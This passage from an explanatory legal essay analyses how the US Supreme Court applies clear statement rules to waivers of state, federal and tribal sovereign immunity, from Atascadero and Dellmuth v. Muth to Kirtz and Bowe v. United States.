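Eskridge and Frickey agreed that the age discrimination law did not cover appointed judges, and thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough to show it. They objected that O'Connor had created a powerful new rule in an easy case.

Eskridge and Frickey also thought the Court had already given good reasons for staying out of this area. In 1976 it had held that Congress could not regulate certain core functions of the states. It abandoned that position in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), because judges had failed to find a workable way of identifying those functions and because states could protect their own interests in Congress. Eskridge and Frickey argued that both reasons applied equally to a rule of interpretation. O'Connor's opinion did not define the protected area much better, describing it variously as anything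 states have traditionally regulated and as the selection of their most important officials.

*Chisom v. Roemer* (1991), decided the same day as *Gregory*, supports this criticism. The Court held that the Voting Rights Act applied to elections of state judges. The majority relied heavily on legislative history and purpose and did not cite *Gregory*. O'Connor joined that majority without explaining why her new rule was irrelevant. In dissent, Justice Scalia suggested possible distinctions, such as that the Act already covered state elections in general. These distinctions may be good, but a legislator drafting a bill about state judges in 1990 could hardly have predicted them.

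Defenders of clear statement rules usually reply that Congress can always pass a clearer law. Congress did so in response to *Atascadero* in 1986, when it expressly removed the states' immunity from claims under the Rehabilitation Act and similar statutes. This shows that Congress could satisfy the rule, but also that Scanlon lost because Congress had not met, in the 1970s, a standard that the Court fully spelled out only in 1985. Eskridge and Frickey called this a kind of "bait and switch".

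Passing a clearer law can also be very difficult. If the President prefers the Court's reading, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, the same majority it needs to propose a constitutional amendment. Eskridge and Frickey also suspected that justices would restrict statutes more freely than they would strike them down, because striking down a law attracts much more political criticism.

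The timing objection is strongest for older statutes. For newer ones, a useful test from Nagle is whether Congress could easily provide the required statement when it first considers the subject. Congress can easily write a sentence removing the states' immunity. Defining how far the federal government has given up its own immunity is harder, because Congress would have to anticipate each kind of claim and remedy. Nagle therefore rejected the strong rule the Court had developed for waivers of federal immunity. He generally supported the Court's approach to reading statutes, so the Court's usual critics were not the only ones who doubted these rules.

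Eskridge and Frickey's last objection was to the Court's choice of values, which they thought favoured private employers, states and the President while neglecting individual rights. For example, in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld a ban on abortion counselling in a federally funded programme. O'Connor, dissenting, would have read the open-ended statute narrowly to avoid the constitutional questions. A reader who cares more about federalism may not share this objection, but can still accept their complaints about vague boundaries and changing standards.

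### Barrett's strong-form canons

Barrett classifies these canons differently. In her 2010 article, she separated canons that break ties from "more aggressive" ones that let a court choose a less plausible reading over the most natural one. She called the aggressive canons "strong-form" in the 2023 opinion where she described lenity as a tiebreaker, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes. Her examples were the canon on avoiding constitutional questions, the clear statement rules protecting federalism and the presumption against retroactivity. She wrote that a strong-form canon counsels a court "to strain statutory text to advance a particular ...".

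Barrett classifies a canon as strong-form if it can require a judge to give up the reading she thinks is best for an inferior but tenable one. Eskridge and Frickey classify canons by the evidence a party needs to overcome them. Their classification has no separate category for tiebreakers, and Barrett's doesn't distinguish *Pennhurst* from *Atascadero*.

The two classifications can therefore give the same canon different-sounding labels. The 1994 table lists consistency with international law as a presumption, but Barrett puts it among the aggressive canons because it can defeat the most plausible reading. Both can be right, because even a modest rebuttable presumption is strong-form by Barrett's test in the close cases where it changes the result. Her label identifies canons that can override a judge's own view of the text, but doesn't indicate how often they will.

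Barrett is also more willing to defend the practice. She found that since the eighteenth century federal courts had been passing over the natural reading of a statute for another its text could bear. She tentatively concluded that courts' power to side with the Constitution over a conflicting statute includes a smaller power to "push – though not force" a statute's language towards constitutional values. Eskridge and Frickey's argument from *Garcia* is a serious reply, because it is hard to derive a smaller power from a larger one that the Court has said it will not use. The reply has lost some force since 1992, because the Court went back to striking down federal laws that exceeded Congress's power over commerce, in decisions such as *United States v. Lopez* (1995).

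Barrett holds that no substantive canon can overcome plain language. *Gregory* fits within that limit fairly comfortably, since the policymaking exclusion could describe judges. *Atascadero* is harder to fit, because the Act contained no exception for states, which were among the largest recipients of the money. A defender could still say that people often use general words without meaning every case they literally cover, so "any recipient" left some room to exclude states.

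## Whether legislative history can count: Dellmuth v. Muth

*Atascadero* required unmistakable language in the statute itself, but some judges thought they could still use legislative history to judge how clear that language was. The federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, for example, looked for some sign in the text that Congress meant to remove the states' immunity, then used committee reports and debates to help decide whether the sign was clear enough. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Dellmuth v. Muth* (1989), a dispute about a year of private school fees.

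### Alex Muth's school year

Alex Muth was a bright boy with a language learning disability and related emotional problems. From 1980 to 1983 he attended public school in the Central Bucks district of Pennsylvania. Under the Education of the Handicapped Act, states that accepted federal money had to make sure each disabled child had an individual education plan. Parents who disagreed with the plan could ask for a hearing and later go to court. In the summer of 1983 Alex's father, Russell Muth, asked for a hearing. That September, shortly before the hearing, he enrolled Alex in a private school for children with learning disabilities.

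The hearing examiner found the plan inappropriate. Both sides appealed to the state's secretary of education, who sent the case back and told the district to revise the plan. The examiner approved the new version, and the secretary upheld that decision in October 1984, after the school year in dispute had ended.

Muth had meanwhile sued the district and the secretary in federal court. The trial court thought the district had offered Alex an appropriate plan, but found that flaws in the state's procedures had delayed the case. It therefore awarded Muth the school fees for 1983–84 and made the district and the state each liable for the full amount. The appeals court agreed. The district did not ask the Supreme Court to review that decision, so the remaining question was whether Muth could collect from the state.

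Pennsylvania conceded that Congress had the power to remove its immunity from claims under the Act, so the justices had to decide only whether Congress had done so. Three other appeals courts had held that it had not, and one had held that it had.

### The three provisions

The appeals court relied mainly on three parts of the Act. The preamble described federal help for "State and local efforts" to educate disabled children as a matter of national interest and equal protection. The section on judicial review let anyone aggrieved by the outcome of the hearing process "bring a civil action" in a state or federal court. A 1986 amendment prevented courts from reducing the legal fees awarded to a winning family if "the State or local educational agency" had unreasonably prolonged the case, and the appeals court inferred that Congress expected states to be parties to these lawsuits.

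Justice Kennedy, writing for five justices, thought none of this was enough. The preamble was a general statement of purpose and had nothing to do with immunity. The appeals court had relied mainly on the judicial review section, but *Atascadero* had already held that a general authorization to sue was insufficient. The 1986 amendment dealt only with fees and did not change whom a family could sue. Muth's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the amendment was not directly relevant.

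The fees amendment was arguably better evidence than Kennedy allowed, since a state that can never be a defendant has few opportunities to drag out a lawsuit. But it did not necessarily imply that families could sue states for damages, because it also covered delays in administrative proceedings. Pennsylvania had caused such a delay while hearing the appeal.

Muth also relied on the Act as a whole. Scanlon had lost in *Atascadero* under a statute whose remedies did not mention the states, whereas this Act mentioned them repeatedly. Kennedy accepted that the states' large role made them "logical defendants" and supported an inference that Congress meant to let families sue them for damages. But he wrote that a permissible inference, "whatever its logical force", was not the clear statement the Court required.

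An inference of the same kind had been enough to overcome the presumption in favour of court review in *Block*, the milk case. Kennedy did not call the inference in *Dellmuth* weak, but it could not overcome the states' immunity because he required something closer to a necessary implication.

### Unequivocal and textual

Muth also had evidence from outside the Act. He argued that the Act could not achieve its goals if states kept their immunity. He also relied on the 1986 law that overrode *Atascadero* by declaring that states were not immune under the Eleventh Amendment, which the Court treats as protecting them from federal lawsuits. That law did not cover Alex's case, because it applied only to violations after October 21, 1986. But Muth argued that the overwhelming support for it showed what Congress had wanted when it passed the education statute in 1975.

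Kennedy thought the 1986 law hurt Muth's case because its explicit language made the education statute look ambiguous. In any event, he wrote, evidence of Congress's intent had to be "both unequivocal and textual", and Muth's evidence met neither requirement.

The word "unequivocal" sets how clear the evidence must be, and Kennedy made that standard very high, adding that "imperfect confidence will not suffice". The word "textual" limits the evidence to the statute's text. A committee report stating that families could sue states for damages would have been unequivocal, but it would not have counted because it was outside the text. The Act's many references to the states did count as textual evidence, but they were not clear enough.

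### Unnecessary or futile

Kennedy argued for excluding legislative history. Judges do not need it when the language of a statute is unmistakably clear, and it cannot help when the language is less clear than that, because the rule requires that clarity in the statute's own language.

Kennedy's argument is valid if judges have to decide how clear a statute is from its text alone. But the appeals court had used legislative history to help decide how clear the statute was, so Kennedy was assuming the point in dispute. His reasoning would also rule out dictionaries, since a judge doesn't need one if the language is clear, and a dictionary can't change the words if it is unclear. Yet judges use dictionaries all the time, because a word that puzzles them at first may turn out to have only one meaning that fits.

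Legislative history can sometimes help in the same way. Suppose the parks ordinance lets the director "sell surplus ground", which could mean plots of land or soil left over from digging ponds. The council's committee report includes a list of the city's surplus ground, with street addresses and acreages. Someone unsure what the ordinance meant would have almost no doubt after reading the list. The report shows which of the two powers the ordinance's words describe, without adding a new one. Kennedy's argument doesn't give a court a good reason to ignore the report, though there might be other good reasons to do so.

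The Supreme Court decided a real case of this kind later the same month, in *Hoffman v. Connecticut Department of Income Maintenance*. Martin Hoffman was the bankruptcy trustee for a convalescent home and for a man who had owed state taxes. He wanted Connecticut to pay about $64,000 for the home's Medicaid services and return about $2,100 it had collected from the taxpayer in the month before his bankruptcy.

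Congress had clearly thought about immunity this time. A section of the Bankruptcy Code applied "notwithstanding any assertion of sovereign immunity". It made governments subject to every provision containing the word "creditor", "entity" or "governmental unit", and it made a court's "determination" of an issue under those provisions binding on them. It was unclear whether courts could order a state to pay money or could only make rulings that the state had to accept, such as a ruling on how much tax a bankrupt person owed.

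The sponsors in both houses had explained that a trustee could use the section to assert "avoiding powers" against a government, meaning powers to undo certain payments that a debtor made before bankruptcy. The federal government proposed a narrower reading of their statements, limited to property that the debtor still owned. Justice White, writing for four justices, mentioned this dispute but did not resolve it. He repeated Kennedy's argument, refused to consider the statements and concluded that the text did not authorize payments from the states. Four justices dissented. Scalia cast the fifth vote for Connecticut, but only because he thought Congress could not remove the states' immunity through bankruptcy law.

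Hoffman was offering evidence about which of two meanings the words had, not asking the Court to add something that Congress had left out. That evidence was futile only because White had already decided not to count it.

There are better arguments for the same exclusion. Both houses of Congress vote on a statute's text and the President signs it, but they don't do this for a committee report. If a state's liability is stated in the text, state officials can learn about it by reading the statute, and members of Congress who want to protect the states can try to remove the clause. Kennedy mentioned the constitutional balance between the federal government and the states, and he could have argued that only enacted words should be able to change it. Anyone making that argument would have to answer Healy's objection to *Gregory*, that legislators can deliberate in a committee report. Kennedy avoided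 this issue by presenting the exclusion as a matter of logic.

### The other opinions

In a one-paragraph concurrence, Scalia joined Kennedy's opinion on the understanding that Congress could still remove states' immunity by clearly making them liable for damages, without mentioning immunity or the Eleventh Amendment. Kennedy had noted that the education statute mentioned neither, which might have suggested that a statute must mention one of them. Because Kennedy needed Scalia's vote for a majority, the decision did not establish such a requirement.

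Justice Brennan dissented, joined by Justices Marshall, Blackmun and Stevens. He started with the text of the Act, which made each state responsible for all education of disabled children within its borders. The Act sometimes required the state to teach them itself, for example if a local district was unable or unwilling to run a programme, and Brennan thought the state would then be the only proper defendant. Because the Act gave families a right to sue without distinguishing between kinds of remedy, he readily inferred that they could sue states for school fees.

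This is a strong argument about the Act, though it does not fit the Muths, who had a local district to sue. One could also reply that families could sue the state in its own courts, which the Act's judicial review section also mentioned. Brennan answered in a footnote that the Court had just suggested, in another case, that it would demand equal clarity before making states answer federal claims in state court. If so, some children might have rights they could not enforce anywhere.

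The legislative history supported Brennan's reading. Senator Williams, one of the Act's main authors, had told Congress that a parent could complain that "a State or local educational agency" had refused services, and that a party unhappy with the outcome could then sue over the original complaint. According to a House report on the later fees amendment, courts were expected to divide the cost between state and local agencies based on how much each was to blame.

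Brennan also objected that the Court was applying a later test to a 1975 statute. When Congress passed the relevant provisions, the Court's recent decisions allowed judges to draw inferences from a statute's structure and to consult its history. Congress could have foreseen the new test, he wrote, only with "a particularly effective crystal ball". He was amazed that Kennedy had compared the education statute with the 1986 law. Congress wrote that law in response to *Atascadero*, so if it showed anything about 1975, it showed that Congress had not known it needed to be so explicit.

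Kennedy replied that he found it hard to believe that Congress had studied the law on immunity in 1975 and then decided to "drop coy hints". But Brennan thought Congress had written enough to satisfy the rules of the time, not that it had been coy.

A better reply to Brennan is that the 1973 decision about state employees had given Congress two years' warning that imposing duties on states did not automatically let private people sue them. But Congress had no similar warning that judges would ignore its reports and debates, because the Court had examined such materials in the 1973 case. Brennan's complaint is therefore stronger against the exclusion of legislative history than against the demand for clear text.

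Blackmun added that the Act satisfied even the *Atascadero* test, and that the majority had made that test stricter again. Stevens, in a separate dissent, distinguished the Eleventh Amendment's actual limits on federal courts from the broader immunity that judges had created. He thought Congress's decision to allow the suits should prevail because *Dellmuth* involved only the judge-made immunity.

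### Clear text on the same day

The Supreme Court found unmistakably clear language in an environmental statute in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989), decided the same day as *Dellmuth*. A plant in Stroudsburg, Pennsylvania, had made gas from coal for about fifty years and left coal tar behind. In 1980 the state struck a large deposit of the tar while digging near a creek to control flooding, and tar began to seep into the water. The federal government reimbursed Pennsylvania $720,000 for the cleanup and sued Union Gas to recover the money. Union Gas argued that Pennsylvania should pay part of it.

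The statute imposed cleanup costs on certain "persons", a term it defined to include states. In 1986 Congress added an exemption for states that had acquired a polluted site involuntarily, such as through bankruptcy. It denied the exemption to any state that had caused or contributed to the pollution, and made such a state liable to the same extent "as any nongovernmental entity".

Writing for a majority on this question, Brennan reasoned that Congress would not have exempted some states from liability unless it thought states were otherwise liable. Pennsylvania answered that states might be liable only to the federal government. Brennan replied that the federal government can sue a state without special permission from Congress, so Pennsylvania's reading would make the comparison with nongovernmental entities pointless. Congress had also used nearly identical words to waive the federal government's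 immunity under the statute.

White dissented on this point, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices O'Connor and Kennedy. He thought Congress might have added the comparison to emphasise that polluting states had to pay the federal government. He also found it strange to read a general removal of immunity into a provision about sites that states had not chosen to own. He accused the majority of assembling scattered fragments "as if it were a legislative quote acrostic".

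Eight of the nine justices found clear language in both statutes or in neither. Only Scalia distinguished them, so his vote decided both cases. His distinction is reasonable, because the environmental statute equated states with private polluters, while the education statute let families sue without specifying whom. Still, anyone drafting a bill in 1989 had to meet a standard that depended heavily on what one justice found clear.

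White and Scalia also disagreed about what had to be clear. White looked for proof that a particular Congress had deliberately removed the states' immunity, which he called a historical fact. He therefore examined the original 1980 statute and the 1986 amendment separately and found no such decision in either. Scalia read them together because he thought a judge's job was to give the text a fair meaning, whatever members of either Congress had in mind.

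Scalia's approach gives a more coherent reason for excluding legislative history. If judges are not trying to discover what legislators intended, records of those intentions have little relevance. White asked what Congress had actually decided, which is a question of historical fact, so it is harder to explain why judges should ignore the historical records. Kennedy had the same difficulty in *Dellmuth* because he described the test as a search for Congress's intention.

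*Union Gas* also held that Congress could remove the states' immunity when regulating commerce. The Court overruled that part of the decision seven years later in *Seminole Tribe*.

### Congress replies

Congress responded to *Dellmuth* the following year. The *Education of the Handicapped Act Amendments of 1990* added a section titled "Abrogation of State sovereign immunity". The current version, in the Department of Education's *Section 1403*, provides that a state "shall not be immune under the 11th amendment" from suit in federal court for violating the Act. Families can obtain the same remedies against a state as against any other public body. Notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress again included a section on the subject when it rewrote the Act in 1997 and 2004.

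Scalia's concurrence had said that Congress did not need to mention the Eleventh Amendment, but Congress mentioned it anyway. This was sensible, because drafters have little reason to try other wording when they know that mentioning the Amendment will work.

The new section applied only to violations after October 30, 1990, so it did not help the Muths. In a 1991 article that Stevens later quoted in a dissent, Eskridge found it striking that Congress "had to pass the same statute three times" (in 1975, 1986 and 1990) to get what it originally wanted. But Congress's membership had changed since 1975, so the 1990 law cannot prove what the earlier Congress intended.

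### From the states to the federal government

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Nordic Village, Inc.* (1992) concerned the same bankruptcy section as *Hoffman*. In 1984 Josef Lah, an officer of a bankrupt company, used $20,000 of its money to pay his personal taxes. The company's trustee wanted the money back from the IRS, which argued that it was immune.

Scalia, writing for seven justices, held that Congress had not clearly allowed courts to order such payments, because the section could plausibly be read in two ways that did not impose liability. Its reference to court determinations might have limited courts to deciding issues and granting orders that did not require payment. Or its opening words, "except as provided in subsections (a) and (b)", might have made those two subsections the only route for money claims. Scalia admitted that other readings were possible, but these two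 were enough to defeat the trustee.

The trustee had also relied on legislative history. Scalia cited *Dellmuth* and answered that clarity missing from the text "cannot be supplied by a committee report". A majority thus adopted White's position in *Hoffman*, which had won only four votes.

The decision also extended *Dellmuth* to cases its reasoning did not cover. Kennedy had defended his strict test as preserving the balance between the federal government and the states. That purpose cannot explain why a federal court should ignore Congress's debates when deciding whether a federal agency must return $20,000. Scalia relied instead on older decisions that required Congress to waive federal immunity unequivocally. Stevens, dissenting with Blackmun, thought the sponsors' statements settled the matter. He accepted that the Court might want Congress to write more clearly, but did not think this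 excused judges from finding out what an existing statute meant.

In *Lane v. Peña* (1996), the Supreme Court applied the same approach to a student's claim for damages. James Lane entered the United States Merchant Marine Academy in 1991 after passing a medical examination. During his first year a doctor diagnosed diabetes, and the Academy dismissed him. A court found that the Academy had violated the Rehabilitation Act and ordered it to take him back. The government did not dispute that order and objected only to paying him damages.

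The Act prohibited discrimination in federal agencies' own programmes. But its remedies section covered only recipients of federal money and any "Federal provider" of it. The Department of Transportation ran the Academy directly, so it was neither. Lane argued that it would make no sense to let students sue an agency for damages when it funded a school but not when it ran one. Justice O'Connor admitted that the scheme was "somewhat bewildering" but did not think this amounted to a clear waiver. She added that legislative history could not supply a waiver that was not clear in the text.

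Lane also relied on the 1986 law that had overridden *Atascadero*. It gave people the same remedies against a state as against "any public or private entity other than a State", and Lane thought "public entity" must include federal agencies. O'Connor found two other possible readings, one of which limited the phrase to bodies such as local school districts and municipal hospitals. She described neither as entirely satisfactory, but Lane's claim failed because their existence made the law too ambiguous to remove the federal government's immunity, even though it had removed the states' immunity in unmistakable terms.

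### Richlin and the other tools

The Supreme Court took a more relaxed approach in *Richlin Security Service Co. v. Chertoff* (2008). Richlin, a small California company, had guarded immigration detainees at Los Angeles airport. After winning a contract dispute with the federal government, it claimed its legal costs, including about $52,000 for paralegals' work. A statute let successful parties recover "fees and other expenses" and set fees at market rates. The government accepted that it owed what the paralegals had cost Richlin's law firm, but no more. The board that heard the claim used salary figures from the internet to estimate that cost at $35 an hour, considerably less than the firm had charged.

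The government relied on a Senate report that listed "paralegal time (billed at cost)" among recoverable expenses. Justice Alito, writing for the Court, discussed this phrase at length and concluded that it could just as easily mean the cost to the client. Richlin objected to any use of the report because it accompanied a bill that the President had vetoed before a later Congress passed the law. Alito did not rule on the objection because he considered the history "a wash".

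The government then argued that courts must read waivers of immunity narrowly. Alito answered that this canon of construction was one tool among several and that the Court had "never held that it displaces the other traditional tools". He had already concluded from the statute's wording and an earlier decision about lawyers' fees that Richlin should receive market rates, so no ambiguity remained for the canon to resolve.

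*Richlin* is hard to reconcile with the strictest reading of *Nordic Village*, where the government needed only a plausible interpretation in its favour. Two of the three appeals judges in *Richlin* had accepted the government's interpretation, which suggests that it was at least plausible. But Alito first worked through the text and the earlier decision, and would have used the canon only if they had left him in doubt. This resembles Kavanaugh's approach to lenity.

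One possible explanation is that the government had already accepted that it owed Richlin something and disputed only the rate. The law professor Gregory Sisk offers a broader version in a 2008 article. He describes the Court's reading of waivers as strict in theory but pragmatic in practice, with a presumption that is strong against new claims or remedies and weakens for questions further from the core of the waiver. That fits *Nordic Village* and *Lane*, where the dispute was whether anyone could recover money at all. The Supreme Court still relied on the canon after *Richlin*, using it in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) to reject a claim for emotional harm.

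The text had already persuaded Alito, and he discussed legislative history to answer the government's evidence, so he did not revive its use to make unclear text clear. Kennedy joined the passage about the Senate report, although he had written in *Dellmuth* that such material would generally be irrelevant. Scalia and Thomas declined to join that passage, and Thomas also declined to join the passages on the earlier decision and on policy.

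### Confirming clear text, or casting doubt on it

*Dellmuth*, *Nordic Village* and *Lane* bar courts from using legislative history to supply a clear statement that the text lacks. A court may still mention history that agrees with a clear text. Under Kennedy's argument, doing so is unnecessary but harmless, because the result would be the same without it.

Whether legislative history can make a clear text doubtful is less certain. In a 1979 passage that White quoted in *Union Gas*, the Court required both clear language and a history showing that Congress had "considered and firmly decided" to remove the states' immunity. Under that test, a state could have won by showing that nobody in Congress had discussed the subject. White quoted the passage on the same day that he joined Kennedy's opinion in *Dellmuth*. He also cited committee reports to support his narrower reading of the environmental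 statute.

Under Kennedy's reasoning, a state should not be able to use legislative history to make clear text unclear, since clear text makes the history unnecessary. *Richlin* did not settle the question. Alito found that the Senate report didn't address the dispute, so he didn't have to decide what would have happened if it had plainly supported the government.

Suppose the ordinance let the director sell any park land, but the committee wrote in its report that this did not include playgrounds. If the neighbour could use the report to stop the sale of a playground, but the director could never use a report to support a sale, the evidence rule would always favour the neighbour. Someone who cares only about protecting parks might accept that. It is harder to accept for anyone who defends the clear statement rule as a way of making the council decide openly in the text, because a committee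 could still undo a decision the council had made that way.

*Dellmuth* concerned only immunity from suit, and judges have not extended its ban on legislative history to every question about clear authorization. Justice Jackson, for example, used legislative history in the 2026 tariff case.

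## How express the text must be

Judges who consider only the statute must still decide how explicit it has to be. Suppose people living near a state-owned factory want to sue the state over pollution, and the state claims immunity. The most demanding judge would require the statute to mention immunity itself, in words such as "states shall not be immune from these lawsuits". A slightly less demanding judge would accept a statute that named the affected party by letting residents sue "a state". A more lenient one would accept a general phrase that covers the state, such as "the owner of any factory". The most lenient would accept a necessary implication from the statute's structure. For example, a statute that never expressly authorized suits against states but set out how a state must pay residents who win one would imply that residents can sue.

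The Supreme Court regularly denies that it requires magic words. It did so in four decisions between 2012 and 2026, but found the statute clear enough in only two of them.

### Naming the immunity or the government

The safest course for Congress is to mention immunity explicitly, as it did after *Dellmuth* when it wrote that states "shall not be immune". But the Court also accepts statutes that name the government without mentioning its immunity, as Scalia said it should in his *Dellmuth* concurrence.

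One example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seminole Tribe of Florida v. Florida* (1996). A 1988 law let Indian tribes run casinos only under an agreement with the state, and required the state to negotiate in good faith. The Seminole Tribe sued Florida in 1991, alleging that the state had refused to negotiate about certain games. The law gave federal courts jurisdiction over claims arising from "the failure of a State to enter into negotiations". It put the burden of proof "upon the State" and provided that a court finding bad faith "shall order the State" to reach an agreement within 60 days. If no agreement was reached, the state had to send a mediator its last best offer.

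Chief Justice Rehnquist thought the law's "numerous references" to the state left no doubt that Congress meant to remove the state's immunity, although none of the provisions he quoted mentioned immunity. Justice Souter, dissenting, would have read the law to allow suits only against state officials. Rehnquist replied that the plain text ruled this out. The tribe still lost, because the majority held that Congress lacked the power to remove the immunity.

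The education law in *Dellmuth* also mentioned states repeatedly, so the number of references cannot explain the different results. That law gave states duties and let families sue, but it did not specify whom they could sue. The gaming law described a lawsuit stage by stage, with the state as the defendant.

Congress can also name the government indirectly, as it did in the statute at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz* (2024). Reginald Kirtz said he had repaid his Department of Agriculture loan in full by mid-2018, but the department kept telling TransUnion, a credit reporting company, that his account was past due. When he complained to TransUnion, it notified the department, which he said did nothing. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets consumers recover damages from "any person" who breaks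 its rules. Another section of the Act, written 26 years before Congress extended the right to sue to cases like his, defines "person" to include a "government or governmental subdivision or agency".

Justice Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, found this clear. He explained that the Court had found clear waivers of immunity "in only two situations". In one, a statute expressly removes immunity. In the other, it creates a claim and explicitly authorizes people to bring it against a government. Dismissing Kirtz's case would cancel a claim that Congress had authorized.

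The government wanted a separate provision about immunity, or at least something more direct than a definition that covered both public and private bodies. It also proposed that courts should find a waiver only if the provision would otherwise have no effect. Kirtz would have lost under that rule, because consumers could still sue private lenders. Gorsuch rejected these arguments, relying on *Kimel v. Florida Board of Regents* (2000), which concerned the age discrimination law from *Gregory*. That law borrowed its remedies from a wage law that let employees sue a "public agency", a term the wage law defined to include "the government of a State". The Court had found this clear even though a reader had to consult both statutes.

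The government also cited *Atascadero*. Gorsuch replied that the Court's approach to immunity was very different then, and he read the decision as requiring only that Congress mention the government. On that reading, *Atascadero* seems less demanding than it did in 1985, but Douglas Scanlon would still lose because the definition of "recipient" that included states was in federal regulations rather than in the Act. If Congress had copied that definition into the Act, Scanlon would probably have won under Gorsuch's approach.

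Gorsuch also addressed the question *Richlin* had left open, whether legislative history can cast doubt on clear text. He wrote that when a waiver is unmistakably clear, no amount of legislative history can "dislodge it". So, at least in immunity cases, neither side can use a committee report to change the result.

### General phrases

In *Lac du Flambeau Band v. Coughlin* (2023), the Court accepted a phrase that did not name the affected party. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Bankruptcy Code Abrogates Tribal Sovereign Immunity* (2023) describes the dispute. Brian Coughlin took out a $1,100 payday loan in 2019 from Lendgreen, a business owned by an Indian tribe, and owed $1,600 by the time he filed for bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing bars creditors from trying to collect, but Lendgreen kept contacting him. When he asked the bankruptcy court to stop it, the tribe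 claimed immunity.

In *Hoffman* and *Nordic Village*, the Court had found a section of the Bankruptcy Code unclear. A later version of that section provides that "sovereign immunity is abrogated as to a governmental unit". Congress had therefore named the immunity, and the dispute was about whose immunity it had removed. The definition of "governmental unit" lists the United States, states, municipalities, foreign states and several others. It does not mention tribes, but it ends with "other foreign or domestic government".

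The tribe lost by eight votes to one. SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, summarizes Justice Jackson's reasoning as a syllogism: the Code removes the immunity of all governments, tribes are governments, so the Code removes the immunity of tribes. The tribe pointed out that the Court's decisions call tribes "domestic dependent nations", which are neither wholly foreign nor wholly domestic. The majority called this argument far-fetched.

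Gorsuch, the lone dissenter, compared the Code to a host's offer of "chocolate or vanilla ice cream". The guest finds Neapolitan in the freezer. It has something in common with both flavours, but the host hasn't clearly given her permission to eat it.

The analogy works if "foreign or domestic" is a list of two kinds of government, but people usually use the phrase to mean everything, as an airline might with flights. The Code's wording is closer to a host's offer of "any ice cream, homemade or bought". A guest would probably take that to include a tub made by a neighbour. Still, Gorsuch's reading was not eccentric, since several appeals courts had held that the section was not specific enough to cover tribes.

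"Any recipient of Federal assistance" was also a general phrase that literally covered the defendant, but it was not enough to remove the state's immunity in *Atascadero*. One difference is that most recipients of federal money have no immunity, so a reader could leave states out of "any recipient" and still have a sensible law about hospitals, universities and contractors. The Bankruptcy Code expressly removed immunity, and its definition covered only governments, so a reader had much less reason to think Congress had forgotten that some of them were sovereign.

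The general phrase was not express enough in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012). Stanmore Cooper, a private pilot, hid his HIV diagnosis from the aviation authorities for years because at first they did not certify pilots with HIV. But he had disclosed it to the Social Security Administration to get disability benefits. In 2002 investigators gave that agency the names of 45,000 pilots, and it returned a list of matches that included Cooper. He pleaded guilty to making a false official writing. He then sued the agencies for sharing his records, claiming humiliation and severe distress but no financial loss.

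The Privacy Act makes the United States liable for "actual damages" when an agency intentionally or wilfully breaks the Act's rules. The Act plainly allowed Cooper to sue the government, but he had to show that "actual damages" included damages for distress.

Justice Alito, writing for five justices, found a plausible reading of "actual damages" that excluded compensation for hurt feelings. Courts had sometimes used the term to mean financial loss alone. The Act also resembled parts of the old law of defamation, in which some victims had to prove a financial loss, called "special damages", before they could recover "general damages" for hurt feelings. Congress had asked a commission to study whether the government should pay general damages. The commission recommended that it should, but Congress never changed the Act.

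Alito admitted that Cooper's reading was not "inconceivable". Three dissenters thought, based on the Act's text and purpose, that it plainly covered all proven harm, including distress. Alito answered that their inference is plausible but "surely is not unavoidable".

Alito also wrote that the Court had never required magic words. Even this decision didn't require them, since Congress could presumably have satisfied him by writing "general damages", a term that doesn't mention distress but has long included it. But Cooper needed the statute to use a phrase with a settled meaning, and Alito described the phrase it did use, "actual damages", as chameleon-like.

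The Fair Credit Reporting Act, at issue in *Kirtz*, also awards "actual damages", and lower courts have read those words to include distress. In *Cooper*, Alito dismissed these decisions partly because none involved the government's immunity. After *Kirtz*, a borrower can sue a federal agency under the Act, but the agency can presumably cite *Cooper* to avoid paying for distress. Oddly, the same two words in the same section would then cover less when the lender is the government than when it is a bank.

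### Necessary implication

Gorsuch's two situations in *Kirtz* leave little obvious room for a statute to remove a government's immunity by necessary implication. *Union Gas* came close to allowing this, since Brennan inferred from an exemption for other states that polluting states were liable. But the environmental statute also listed states among the "persons" who had to pay.

English judges accept necessary implication openly. In *Simms* (1999), prisoners who said they were wrongly convicted wanted to give interviews to journalists. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that general prison rules did not justify the policy preventing this. Lord Hoffmann wrote that without "express language or necessary implication to the contrary", judges presume that even very general words leave basic rights intact. In *Morgan Grenfell* (2002), the judges held that a tax inspector's broad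 power to demand documents did not override the confidentiality of a bank's legal advice. Lord Hobhouse explained that a necessary implication must follow logically from the express words; it is not enough that Parliament would sensibly have included it. Kennedy drew much the same line in *Dellmuth* when he refused to act on a "permissible inference". The English test therefore helps someone relying on general words little more than *Atascadero* does, but it allows an argument from the structure of a statute to succeed.

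### *Bowe v. United States*

An argument from structure failed in *Bowe v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in January 2026. Michael Bowe pleaded guilty in 2008 to charges arising from an attempted robbery. Ten years of his 24-year sentence were for using a gun in a "crime of violence". Supreme Court decisions in 2019 and 2022 made it likely that his other offences did not count as crimes of violence. But Bowe had already challenged his sentence once, so he needed permission from a federal appeals court to try again. The court turned him down several times, most recently because he had raised the same claim before, and he asked the Supreme Court to review the latest denial.

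Whether it could do so depended on how two sections of a 1996 law fitted together. One of them, section 2244, sets five relevant rules for state prisoners who want to bring a repeat challenge. The prisoner must apply to an appeals court, three judges must decide, the prisoner must make a preliminary showing, and the judges have 30 days to rule. Under the fifth rule, neither side can challenge their decision by asking for a rehearing "or for a writ of certiorari". A writ of certiorari is the order by which the Supreme Court takes a case, so a state prisoner cannot ask the Court to review a refusal.

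The section for federal prisoners, such as Bowe, has no ban on certiorari. It requires a panel of the appeals court to certify a repeat motion "as provided in section 2244". All nine justices agreed that these words brought in the first four rules, but they disagreed about whether the words also brought in the ban on certiorari.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for five justices, required a "clear indication" that Congress wanted to bar this class of prisoners from the Supreme Court. She took the phrase from *Castro v. United States* (2003), another federal prisoner's case. She said this did not require Congress to use magic words. Judges should look at both text and structure, but a provision they can "reasonably" read in more than one way is not clear enough.

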